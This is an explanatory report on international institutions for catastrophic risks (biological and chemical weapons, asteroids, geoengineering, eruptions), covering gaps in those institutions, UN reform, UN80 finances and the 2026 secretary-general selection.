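By 2023, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. Their task was easier than that of biological inspectors would be, because armies needed chemical weapons by the tonne. Chemical manufacturers had also helped negotiators design the inspections, and the Cold War had ended.

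Syria shows how much an inspectorate can achieve. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. Its forces later used sarin and chlorine again. After Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation in 2017, OPCW members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Majority voting allowed the OPCW to assign blame despite Russia's veto at the UN, but the penalty was slight. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the weapons programme, far more than Syria had declared. No member has ever used the convention's strongest procedure to request an inspection of an undeclared site.

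The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit began in 2007 with three staff, and member states added a fourth post in 2022. Toby Ord pointed out in 2020 that the convention's annual budget, about $1.4 million, was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Member states are supposed to report on their relevant laboratories and activities every year, but many do not.

In 2022 they also created a working group to strengthen the convention. At its August 2026 session, the group made progress on designing a body to review scientific developments, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. Delegates remained divided over transfers of biological materials and technology. Some wanted easier access for peaceful uses, while others insisted on their right to refuse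 exports that might contribute to weapons. The group works by consensus and had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the working group on 7 December 2026 that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent scientific body (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel.

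### Accidents and engineered pathogens

An accident during peaceful research does not violate the Biological Weapons Convention. The International Health Regulations require a government to report a dangerous outbreak from a laboratory, but do not set rules for running the laboratory. WHO publishes safety advice and regularly inspects the two laboratories, in Russia and the United States, that hold the last known stocks of smallpox. Elsewhere, safety is up to national governments, whose rules vary widely.

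The search for the origin of Covid exposed this gap. WHO's expert group concluded in 2025 that the available evidence suggested the virus spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not provided the early genetic data and laboratory records the group had asked for, and WHO could not compel it to. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, but that power does not cover an outbreak of unknown origin. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has proposed a joint assessment mechanism under the Secretary-General for such cases, and Kazakhstan proposed a more ambitious International Agency for Biological Safety in 2020. Governments have created neither body, and investigators from either would still need a country's permission to enter.

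Private misuse is also mainly a matter for national law. Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges every state to forbid non-state groups from acquiring biological weapons and to control the relevant materials, but leaves the details to each government. Insiders are particularly hard to guard against. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

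Companies that make DNA to order can stop some attempts to make biological weapons by checking whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. A group of large suppliers has done this voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative helped launch the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva non-profit that provides free screening software and develops standards. States did not create it, and it cannot require anyone to screen.

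The effectiveness of screening depends on the least careful supplier, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Companies that screen also bear costs that their competitors avoid. Rules for buyers could reduce both problems. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, which would have given foreign suppliers a reason to comply, much as the ozone treaty's trade limits gave countries a reason to join. President Trump ordered a replacement for this policy in May 2025, but officials missed the 90-day deadline for writing it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening a legal requirement in the EU.

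The software will also need constant updating. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening tools had missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The tools' developers improved them before the team published, and the improved tools caught most of these versions, but not all.

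## Which catastrophic risks does no institution have charge of?

Nuclear weapons, climate change and infectious disease each have treaties and at least one organisation responsible for them, however weak. Some other catastrophic risks have neither. Researchers have tried to identify these by listing catastrophic risks and looking for the institutions that deal with each.

### Ten subjects on one map

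The fullest attempt to answer this question is Rhodes and Kemp's *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2024). They counted as catastrophic any risk that could plausibly kill a tenth of the world's people, and listed eight such hazards from earlier reports and discussions with colleagues. They then added two "drivers", inequality and ecological collapse, which leave societies more vulnerable. They had reviewed suggested causes of the collapse of past civilisations, and these two were left after they dropped those they had already covered or thought too theoretical to map.

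For each subject, Rhodes and Kemp collected the relevant treaties and international organisations. They also included expert networks, campaign groups and companies, because governments have done very little on some subjects. They treated each collection as a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping bodies and agreements on one subject, none of which ranks above the others. The results describe the situation in 2019, before governments set up most of their present institutions for AI.

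| Subject | What existed in 2019 | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties, IAEA safeguards | Preparing for the aftermath |
| Climate change | UN climate treaties and many related bodies | Extreme warming and tipping points |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | WHO, animal health and food agencies, two weapons conventions | Verification for biological weapons, weak national health systems |
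| Asteroid impact | Detection and warning networks | Preparing for an impact |
| Artificial intelligence | Voluntary principles, company safety work | Binding rules on highly capable systems, cyberwar and autonomous weapons |
| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding decisions | Binding rules on research or use |
| Super-eruptions | Networks of observatories | A body with a mandate, preparing for the effects |
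| Unknown risks | Scattered foresight work | A regular global search |
| Ecological collapse | Hundreds of agreements | Nitrogen, phosphorus, fresh water and airborne particles |
| Inequality | Exchange of tax information | Any direct rules |

The original edition of *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), says in its summary that only the risks in the first three rows have dense clusters of rules. But the number of rules is a poor guide to how well they work. Governments have made about 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements but have no overall framework for nitrogen pollution, and the targets for it are spread across treaties on climate, air pollution, biodiversity and regional seas. The climate treaties contain no procedure for responding rapidly if a tipping point is approaching. Nuclear treaties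 are meant to prevent a war, but hardly anyone plans how to feed the survivors if one happens.

The map records the judgement of two researchers and has no common scale, so it cannot show which gap is the most dangerous. It also depends on the initial list of eight hazards, which omits severe solar storms, although Blong's *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* (2021) includes one.

Rhodes and Kemp's chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* ends with five recommended steps:

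- look for policies that reduce several risks at once;
- study how drivers and hazards affect each other, and where the tipping points lie;
- explore "tail risk treaties", under which countries would quickly step up their efforts after an early warning of catastrophic change;
- check whether action on one risk makes another worse, in which case a coordinating body for the whole UN system might help;
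- build up the UN's capacity for foresight and oversight.

All five call for research or groundwork rather than a new institution. Rhodes and Kemp think the obvious priority is better general preparation for disasters, because it would help no matter what caused the disaster.

The UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, started from a catalogue of 302 hazards. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked specialists which of these could grow into a global catastrophe, and used 254 responses. Ten hazards qualified, including volcanic gases, pandemics, nuclear winter and infrastructure failure, but asteroids did not. The catalogue appeared to have no entries on AI, so Stauffer and colleagues discussed AI separately, along with climate change, as a possible amplifier of other hazards. They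 concluded that present arrangements suit events of known frequency and manageable severity, but are unfit for the worst cases.

A background review for the same two organisations, Sundaram and Mani's *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025), reports that governments deal with these risks one hazard at a time. An institution may not recognise that something within its mandate could become catastrophic. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, applies in the same way to a small attack and to one that could kill hundreds of millions. The review agrees with Rhodes and Kemp about the gaps, but it is weak confirmation because it relies on their study and comes from the same Cambridge centre.

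### Asteroids: two networks and a threshold

Asteroids have the best-organised international response of the neglected risks. In 2013 the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space recommended closer international coordination, and two networks followed. The International Asteroid Warning Network links the observatories and institutions that find and track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which had 20 members in October 2025, brings together space agencies that could help to deflect one. Neither is a UN specialised agency, and neither can give orders to a government.

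The warning network and the planning group agreed in advance on when to act. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), the warning network issues an alert when an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. The planning group starts assessing missions if the object is more than 50 metres across and could hit within 50 years.

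On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid that met both tests. Three centres calculated its orbit independently, and by 29 January 2025 they put the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 at 1.3 percent. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs notified every member state, the first time it had done so under these rules. The asteroid seemed to be between 40 and 90 metres across. The possible impact sites lay along a line from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia.

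The planning group met within days and decided it was too early to design a mission. The chance of impact rose to 3.1 percent, then fell to 0.004 percent by 24 February. This pattern is common because, as astronomers narrow down where an asteroid might pass, Earth at first takes up a larger share of the remaining zone. The calculated chance therefore rises, then falls once the zone no longer includes Earth.

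Later observations put the asteroid's width at about 60 metres, which meant it could cause severe damage up to 80 kilometres away but not a global catastrophe. Detection and notification both worked. The episode did not test deflection, but NASA had shown in 2022 that this was possible when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes. Astronomers have found more than 96 percent of the estimated number of asteroids over a kilometre wide, which are large enough to alter the global climate.

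The arrangement relies heavily on American money and expertise, and Rhodes and Kemp worry about what would happen if a major partner withdrew. The planning group can only present options to governments. A deflection that partly failed could move the point of impact from one country to another, and no body has a clear mandate to decide whether to take that risk.

Staff at the Global Challenges Foundation contrast the 1 percent threshold for asteroid alerts with the lack of any comparable trigger for a collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe, which they consider far more likely. This shows how uneven governments' attention is, but the two problems also differ. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path to the day, whereas nobody knows exactly at what point the currents would collapse, and the experiments with students in Magdeburg suggest that such uncertainty makes cooperation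 much harder. An asteroid alert also costs governments almost nothing, while acting on a warning about the currents would mean cutting emissions faster.

### Solar geoengineering: scattered rules

Governments have written no treaty to regulate solar geoengineering, though several treaties touch on it. They responded to American attempts to use the weather as a weapon in Vietnam with a 1976 convention that forbids hostile or military use of techniques that modify the environment. Its preamble welcomes peaceful uses, which would include cooling the planet.

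In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity decided that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until it had an adequate scientific basis. They made an exception for small, controlled studies. The decision is not binding, and the United States, one of the countries most able to develop the technology, does not belong to the convention. Rhodes and Kemp also doubt that the duty under customary law to prevent serious harm to other countries would deter a determined state.

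Governments have not even agreed to study the question together. Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly for an expert assessment in 2019 and for an expert group in 2024, but withdrew both proposals when other countries objected. Some African governments want an agreement not to use the technology, and fear that an official study would make it more acceptable.

Yet the lack of rules may hold back careful researchers more than reckless ones. A British team gave up a planned test of delivery equipment after a public backlash, while a small American company released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 without asking the government. In 2017, the Global Priorities Project recommended international rules for research, partly because the lack of them might be discouraging safe work.

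The project also warned that if countries relied on a thick layer of reflecting particles and then stopped renewing it for more than a few months, the warming it had been preventing would arrive very quickly. A war or a pandemic could interrupt the renewal, so one catastrophe could set off another, and a lead body would need to plan for this danger.

### Eruptions and lost harvests

A super-eruption happens roughly every 17,000 years, by the estimate Rhodes and Kemp use, while a globally catastrophic asteroid arrives only once in several hundred thousand years. Yet super-eruptions get much less institutional attention. A worldwide association coordinates 80 volcano observatories in 33 countries and regions, but no organisation has a specific mandate for super-eruptions, as Sparks notes in *Supervolcanic eruption* (2022). Countries have no common alert scale, and some volcanoes lack adequate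 monitoring. Contributors to an international database of volcanic unrest may hold back new data for two years. Airlines are better served, since nine regional centres warn them about ash.

One reason for the difference is that nobody can stop an eruption, so there is no equivalent of a deflection mission to plan. The useful work is preparing for the effects, and a mandate limited to super-eruptions would be too narrow for that. Blong estimates that eruptions of the next size down happen at least once every few hundred years on average. Mani, Tzachor and Cole's *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (2021) argues that still smaller eruptions could do worldwide damage, because so much critical infrastructure is close to active volcanoes.

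The greatest global danger from a super-eruption is probably hunger, because particles high in the atmosphere would dim the sun. A large asteroid impact or a nuclear war would have the same effect. The Global Priorities Project cites one model of an all-out nuclear war in which temperatures fall by about 8°C and farming becomes impossible for four to five years.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization monitors harvests, and its World Food Programme delivers food aid. But food aid depends on somebody having food to spare, and neither body was designed for harvests failing on every continent at once. Plans to ration stocks, keep trade open and switch to hardier crops would help whatever the cause. This work currently falls to general disaster agencies, which Rhodes and Kemp consider inadequate. The main UN agreement on disasters, the Sendai Framework (2015–2030), concentrates on smaller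 natural hazards.

### What falls between the subjects

Food loss is easy to overlook when each agency studies a single cause. Governments also lack a body that regularly compares catastrophic risks. Such comparisons are difficult because estimates can measure different outcomes. Sundaram and Mani report that Toby Ord put the existential risk from supervolcanoes over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, while Mani and a co-author put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption as high as 1 in 6. They warn that low estimates can deprive a hazard of funding. But Ord was estimating the chance that an eruption would permanently ruin humanity's future, while the higher figure is for an eruption about the size of Tambora in 1815, which humanity survived.

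An official body could at least insist on common definitions. The research organisation RAND compared six catastrophic risks for the US government in 2024, so such comparisons are feasible. The UN published a Global Risk Report in 2025, but based its rankings on an opinion survey.

Nobody has the job of studying how the risks interact, either. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Lopez-Claros and Miller, 2026), a commentary on the Global Challenges Foundation's report, gives the example of AI-assisted cyberattacks on old nuclear command systems, which could lead a government to mistake an accident for an attack. Measures against one risk can also increase another. For instance, building more nuclear reactors would cut emissions but could spread skills and materials useful for weapons.

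Unknown risks are even harder to assign to an institution. Some governments and scientific academies look for emerging threats, but no global body brings their findings together. Rhodes and Kemp suggest adapting existing monitoring systems, since doctors might notice the symptoms of a new danger before anyone knew its source.

### One body for all of them?

In 2017 the Global Priorities Project proposed a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction, listing it alongside declarations, reports and training courses as a way to build international support. The office would therefore have served more to draw attention to the risks than to regulate them. Another option is an expert panel, like the IPCC, to assess all the risks together.

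Some partners of the Global Challenges Foundation have narrower ideas. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, is exploring a Global Climate and Nature Council, and a research centre at the United Nations University wants a UN commissioner for future generations. Governments rejected a similar post of ombudsman at a UN conference in 2012. The proposed UN Emergency Platform would bring governments and agencies together only after a global shock had begun.

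The main objection to a single body is that, with so broad a mandate, it would write reports but have no power. Governments let nuclear inspectors into their plants because they knew what the inspectors would look for. They are very unlikely to grant similar access to an office that covers anything that might end civilisation. The UN Environment Programme is supposed to coordinate environmental agreements, but it has too little money and often struggles to do so. A risk office would face the same difficulty with health, weapons, space and food agencies, none of which would have to obey it.

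Lopez-Claros and Miller agree that no single institution could manage all these risks, but they still want to give international bodies more authority through a revised UN Charter with stronger powers of enforcement.

The objection is convincing about enforcement but much less so about assessment. The asteroid networks have no power over governments either, but their warnings led to action because everyone had agreed beforehand who would do what at each level of risk. A small risk office could arrange similar triggers with existing agencies, starting with one for a worldwide harvest failure. These would work best where the first response is cheap, and three decades of IPCC reports suggest that they would achieve much less where the response is expensive.

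Such an office would also need expertise from a wider range of countries than the field now draws on. Sundaram and Mani found that about 65 percent of the English-language publications they counted came from the United States and Britain, and about 1 percent from Africa. Governments that had no part in choosing the risks would have little reason to act on the warnings. The talks on a successor to the Sendai Framework could give these governments a say in that choice, and could add extreme disasters to an agreement that a UN office already supports.

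## How far can the United Nations be reformed?

The General Assembly could create a small risk office by a vote. Members would have to amend the Charter to change the veto or to let a UN body give governments new kinds of orders. They have amended it only three times, and the latest amendment took effect in 1973.

### Amending the Charter

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, two-thirds of all members (129 of 193) must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly, and two-thirds must then ratify it under their own constitutions, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Because the rule counts all members rather than those voting, staying away has the same effect as voting against. Any 65 states can therefore block an amendment, and so can a single permanent member by not ratifying it. US ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting.

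Article 109 allows a conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one, and no permanent member can veto that decision. But any change the conference proposed would need the same 129 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members. In 1945, states unhappy with the veto won a promise that the Assembly would consider at its tenth annual session whether to hold a conference. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold one at an appropriate time, but it has never done so.

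| Adopted | In force | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1965 | Security Council grew from 11 to 15 members, and decisions needed 9 votes instead of 7; Economic and Social Council grew from 18 to 27 |
| 1965 | 1968 | Calling a review conference needed 9 votes in the Security Council instead of 7 |
| 1971 | 1973 | Economic and Social Council grew from 27 to 54 |

The UN had 51 members in 1945 and more than 110 by the end of 1963. Many of the new members were former colonies, and the amendments to the UN Charter made room for them by enlarging the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council. None of the amendments gave the UN a new power or changed the veto.

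The first amendment to the UN Charter shows that a permanent member can change its mind. France and the Soviet Union voted against enlarging the Security Council, and the United States and Britain abstained, but all four had ratified the change by August 1965. Refusing would have offended dozens of new states whose support they were competing for. They also lost little power in a larger Council, since they kept their vetoes.

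Governments have since failed to make even harmless changes. In 2005 world leaders agreed to delete the Charter's references to the "enemy states" of the Second World War, but they are still there. Governments have been discussing another enlargement of the Security Council since 1993. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats. Italy, Pakistan and others oppose any new permanent seats, while African governments want two for Africa, with a veto for as long as any other member has one. New members would make the Council more representative, but each additional veto would make it harder for the Council to act in a catastrophe.

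Some reformers want a conference to review the whole UN Charter, because governments could then make trades that a single amendment does not allow, such as new Security Council seats in return for limits on the veto. Opponents fear that some states would use the conference to weaken the Charter's ban on force. That risk is smaller than it sounds, because any change would also have to be ratified by 129 states, including all five permanent members.

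### What members have changed without amendment

The Charter never mentions peacekeeping. When Israel invaded Egypt in 1956, Britain and France, which were about to join the invasion, vetoed Security Council action. The General Assembly then met under its 1950 resolution, which allows it to take up matters blocked by a veto, and sent the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, with Egypt's consent. France and the Soviet Union later refused to pay for Assembly-backed operations, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the costs were legitimate expenses of the UN.

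The Assembly has also created lasting institutions by resolution, including the UN Environment Programme in 1972 and the Human Rights Council in 2006. Since 2022 it has met to debate any Security Council veto within ten working days. The Assembly cannot overturn the veto, but the debate puts pressure on the state that cast it to explain itself.

The Security Council has stretched the meaning of a "threat to the peace". In September 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, its first such use for a disease outbreak. The General Assembly endorsed the UN's first emergency health mission the next day. By then the virus had been spreading for about nine months, so most of the delay was in getting governments to pay attention. In 2021 Ireland and Niger attempted a similar step for climate change, proposing a resolution on its role in conflicts. Twelve of the Council's fifteen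 members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it.

Members can therefore reform much of the UN without amending the Charter, as long as the General Assembly needs only to make recommendations, spend money or set up an office, or no permanent member objects to what the Security Council wants to do. These methods do not help when a government refuses to cooperate. The UN force in Egypt had to leave in 1967 when Egypt withdrew its consent, and war followed within weeks.

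### From existential risk to "complex global shocks"

Guterres tried to extend this kind of reform to the worst risks. In his September 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, he urged governments to identify the catastrophic and existential risks they face. He proposed regular reports on global risks, an envoy for future generations, and an "Emergency Platform" that would start automatically in a large enough crisis, whatever its cause. The Stimson Center (2024), an American think tank, links the demand for a bigger UN role to Covid, rising living costs and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

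The United Nations policy brief *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) set out how the platform would work. It would be a set of protocols, with no permanent staff or building. The Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to activate it after consulting governments. The Secretary-General would then bring together states, UN agencies, development banks, companies and scientists, and ask them for specific commitments. The arrangement would last for a limited period, and existing agencies would keep their mandates. Possible triggers included a major biological event, a collapse of digital networks and a disaster in space.

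Supporters saw the platform as an easy way to avoid spending the first weeks of a crisis arguing about who should call a meeting. But some governments did not want a Secretary-General to decide that an emergency existed, and feared that the UN would then interfere in their affairs. Others thought the platform would duplicate the work of agencies that already handle emergencies.

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future on 22 September 2024. Its opening warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make", but the commitment that follows, Action 54, is much weaker than the Secretary-General's proposal.

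| | Secretary-General's proposal, 2023 | Pact for the Future, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Standing authority from the Assembly | Existing authority only |
| Trigger | Secretary-General's decision, after consultations | None |
| Form | Protocols agreed in advance | Approaches for the Secretary-General to consider with member states |

The practical loss was smaller than it appears from the table, because a Secretary-General can call a meeting without special permission. In March 2022, Guterres set up a group to deal with the effects of the war in Ukraine on food, energy and finance. But governments refused to agree in advance when such a response should start and what each would contribute. The lack of agreement matters most in a fast-moving disaster such as harvests failing on several continents, when each exporter may ban sales abroad before anyone has met.

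Guterres's staff have carried out the weaker request on schedule. According to *Action 54(a)*, a United Nations page that tracks the Pact, an internal team was in place by the end of April 2025. By the end of June, it had written a short paper mapping existing mechanisms and defining terms. The next step listed was to consult member states.

The Stimson Center's later *Global Governance Innovation Report 2025* found slow but visible progress on the Pact as a whole. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, officials and diplomats met in February 2026 to discuss how to keep up momentum and how the Pact fits with the UN's other reforms. States will formally review the Pact in September 2028, seven years after Guterres first proposed the platform.

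### UN80 and the money

Those other reforms are called UN80, after the organisation's eightieth anniversary. Guterres launched the initiative in March 2025 to save money in the Secretariat, cut back the UN's accumulated mandates, and reorganise its agencies and programmes.

Members have passed more than 40,000 resolutions and decisions since 1946, according to the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress Report* (2026). About 4,000 are still in force as instructions to staff, and 86 percent of the Secretariat's mandates do not specify when to review or end them. In 2024 the staff serviced over 27,000 meetings and wrote over 2,000 reports. The Assembly has now adopted a resolution on how to write, fund and review mandates, though members do not have to retire any.

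Guterres presented UN80 as more than a way to cut costs, but it began as the UN was running out of money. Core contributions from the main donor countries to the UN system fell by 27 percent from 2024 to 2025, the largest fall on record. Agencies can spend core funding as their governing boards decide, rather than on a project a donor has picked. Its share of the system's income had already dropped from 44 percent in 2011 to 28 percent in 2024. Preparation for rare disasters is likely to suffer from this shift away from core funding, because it seldom produces results that donors can report at home.

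Members also pay their compulsory dues late, or not at all. Unpaid dues for the regular budget and peacekeeping nearly doubled from $3.4 billion in 2022 to $6.6 billion in April 2026. They were still above $6.5 billion in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). Jose Navarro, a financial controller, writes in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) that the United States paid $827 million that month and still owed about $4.2 billion. In the autumn of 2025 the Secretariat had to borrow from a reserve fund, a special account and the accounts of closed war crimes tribunals.

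An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. Suppose members approve a budget of 100 but pay only 85, so the UN spends 85. The rule treated the other 15 as unspent money and required the UN to credit it back to members, including those that had not paid. In June 2026 the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial under which the UN returns unspent money only if it has the cash. Without that change it would have had to return $420 million in January 2027, about 13 percent of its 2026 regular budget, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the change gave the UN time but its finances still needed repair.

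The UN's 2026 regular budget is over 9 percent smaller than the previous year's and funds 21 percent fewer posts, according to the progress report, though Navarro puts the budget cut at about 7 percent. The UN has also sent home a quarter of its peacekeeping troops. For 2027, Guterres has proposed cutting the budget by a further 1.2 percent, to $3.3 billion. He also wants to abolish or downgrade some senior posts and move others to cheaper cities, chiefly Nairobi. He warned that efficiency cannot make up for unpaid dues, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026).

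### The mergers so far

The structural proposals have moved more slowly than the cuts. Guterres wanted to close UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV, by the end of 2026 and pass its work to other agencies. The UNAIDS board refused on 26 October, after objections from activists and from countries that use or fund the programme. *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the alternative, a smaller hub that collects data and coordinates while other agencies do the technical work. UNAIDS had already shrunk from 608 staff to 294.

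Guterres also asked for a study of merging UN Women with the UN Population Fund, which works on reproductive health. In September, women's organisations feared that he would push the merger through (Cullinan, *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues*, 2026). The British government said that month that it had not seen enough evidence to justify the merger and that neither body's mandate was up for negotiation (UK Parliament, *UN Population Fund and UN Women*, 2026). A study of merging the UN Development Programme with the office that manages projects for other agencies was still unfinished in May.

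The merger of two training institutes has gone more smoothly. It should cut their combined staff by 26 percent and save up to $7 million, according to Arete News' *U.N. training merger to cut staffing by 26% under UN80 reforms* (2026). The full saving would be about 0.2 percent of the UN's regular budget.

Little of what Guterres has proposed concerns catastrophic risk. The most relevant parts are a review of how to coordinate the many environmental treaties, which was due to reach him in June, and a shared centre for strategic foresight. He also proposed moving the UN's disarmament research institute into its disarmament office so that its analysis would feed into negotiations. Guterres invited member states to suggest structural changes, but none had formally done so by May 2026.

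### An order to leave 66 bodies

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States, the UN's largest contributor, to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN system. The most prominent was the climate convention, and the United States was already leaving WHO. The list also included UN Women, the Population Fund and both training institutes, so the UN has been planning mergers among bodies that the United States no longer wants to fund.

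Many of these bodies are offices or programmes of the UN, and a country cannot withdraw from them while it remains a UN member. For these bodies, the order required American officials to stop participating and paying, as far as the law allows. The UN replied that dues for the regular budget remain a legal obligation, even if a government objects to a particular office.

The American government withdrew from international institutions selectively. It left many of those concerned with climate, development and women's rights, but stayed in the bodies that deal with war and nuclear weapons, including the Security Council, where it keeps its veto, and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

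### No agreed Secretary-General

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and members had not agreed on a successor by early December. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate. Before it votes formally, the Council tests support in secret polls, in which members mark each candidate "encourage" or "discourage". In later rounds the permanent members use red ballots, so everyone can see how many potential vetoes a candidate faces.

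In mid-October, none of the seven candidates for UN secretary-general had the support of all five permanent members of the Security Council, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). The tenth poll, on 30 November, also failed. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who runs the UN's trade body, led with 11 votes in favour and 4 against, but two of the four came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates who entered late, had 8 in favour and 5 against, but only one of the five came from a permanent member. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had three permanent members against him.

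The American ambassador said the Council might have to make "contingency plans", and some diplomats expected a senior official to act as caretaker (ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026)). The Council has decided late before, settling on Kurt Waldheim on 21 December 1971. In 1950, when the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the Assembly extended his term by its own vote. But Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, who had expected a deal before Christmas, said a vacancy was becoming more likely each day.

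A caretaker Secretary-General would have trouble finishing UN80, because someone still has to persuade reluctant boards and donors to accept the remaining mergers. The Pact also relies on the Secretary-General to bring governments together in a global shock, and a caretaker would have less standing to do so.

### The case for gradual reform

Supporters of gradual reform can accept all of this and still argue that the UN is the best place to start. Almost every country already belongs to it, including the rivals whose cooperation matters most, and they keep meeting there even when they are hardly speaking elsewhere. Only one member, Indonesia, has announced that it was leaving, and it returned the following year.

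The UN also has legal powers that would be very hard to give a new body. In 2004, for example, the Security Council ordered states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups, and the order bound every member at once. Some of the most important countries might have stayed out of a treaty with the same content. Treaties can also take a long time. Countries still cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement, which was adopted more than a year ago.

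Reform is also easier than creating a new body, because the UN already has offices in most countries, legal immunities, and staff who know how to run a conference or a relief operation. Many reforms need no treaty. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) sorts ideas for fixing the UN's finances by who has the authority to carry them out. The new rule on unspent money, for example, needed only a decision by the General Assembly.

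The UN can act fast when its members want it to, as the overnight approval of the Ebola mission shows. Small changes also add up. Peacekeeping began as an improvisation and became one of the UN's main activities, although nobody could have passed it as a Charter amendment in 1956.

Navarro gives the main reply to those who cite UN80 as proof that this approach works: "Hiring freezes, deferred programs, and emergency borrowing are not reform." He accepts that the UN has duplicated mandates and too much bureaucracy, but argues that nobody can judge an organisation's efficiency when its spending depends on whether its members happened to pay. The sequence of events supports him. UNAIDS lost more than half its staff before its board had decided what the programme should do, and the peacekeepers went home for lack of money, whether or not the places they left had become safer.

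In the United Nations' *Shifting Paradigms*, his 2025 report on structural change, Guterres concedes that no one would design the system today exactly as it stands. The 2026 progress report describes UN80 as practical, not an attempt to redesign the system from first principles. Some of the savings do look like real improvements. For example, ten payroll centres have become one team, and its productivity rose by 67 percent by the UN's own figures. But improvements like this do not make anyone responsible for dealing with a worldwide harvest failure.

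That is a weak argument against gradual reform in general, because UN80 was not meant to fill such gaps. The Emergency Platform is a fairer test. It needed no Charter amendment, treaty or new agency and very little money, yet governments still declined to authorise it in advance, so the Charter's amendment rule cannot explain the refusal. They did not want the UN to have a standing power to declare emergencies of any kind, and they would probably object to giving a new organisation the same power. They would give up much less by accepting a trigger for one well-defined danger, such as a worldwide harvest failure, and the Assembly could adopt it by resolution.

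## Is it better to change an existing body or to create a new one?

Reforming the UN is slow, but a new organisation would not necessarily do better. The same governments would have to agree on its powers, then recruit members, raise money and hire staff. Political scientists have studied how governments choose between changing an existing body and creating a new one, how long the resulting bodies last, and whether treaties change what states do.

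### Why governments seldom start afresh

Governments facing a new problem usually work through four options in order, according to Jupille, Mattli and Snidal in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013). They first use the body that already handles the subject, such as the World Health Organization for a new virus. If several bodies could do the job, they select the one that suits them best. If none fits, they change one, for example by revising its treaty. They create a new body only when the first three options don't give a tolerable result.

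Jupille and colleagues assume that governments have limited foresight and stop at the first option that is good enough, whereas much earlier theory assumed that governments compare every option and pick the best. Jupille and colleagues therefore expect new bodies to be rare, slow to arrive and most likely after a breakdown, as in 1944 and 1945. One of their examples is the Mixed Courts of Egypt, the first international tribunals for commercial disputes. Merchants were asking for such a system by the mid-nineteenth century, but the courts did not open until 1876. They survived a British occupation, a world war and the Depression, and closed only in 1949.

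This describes what governments do, but it would be a poor guide to what they should do about extinction, because they cannot wait for an arrangement to fail before they act.

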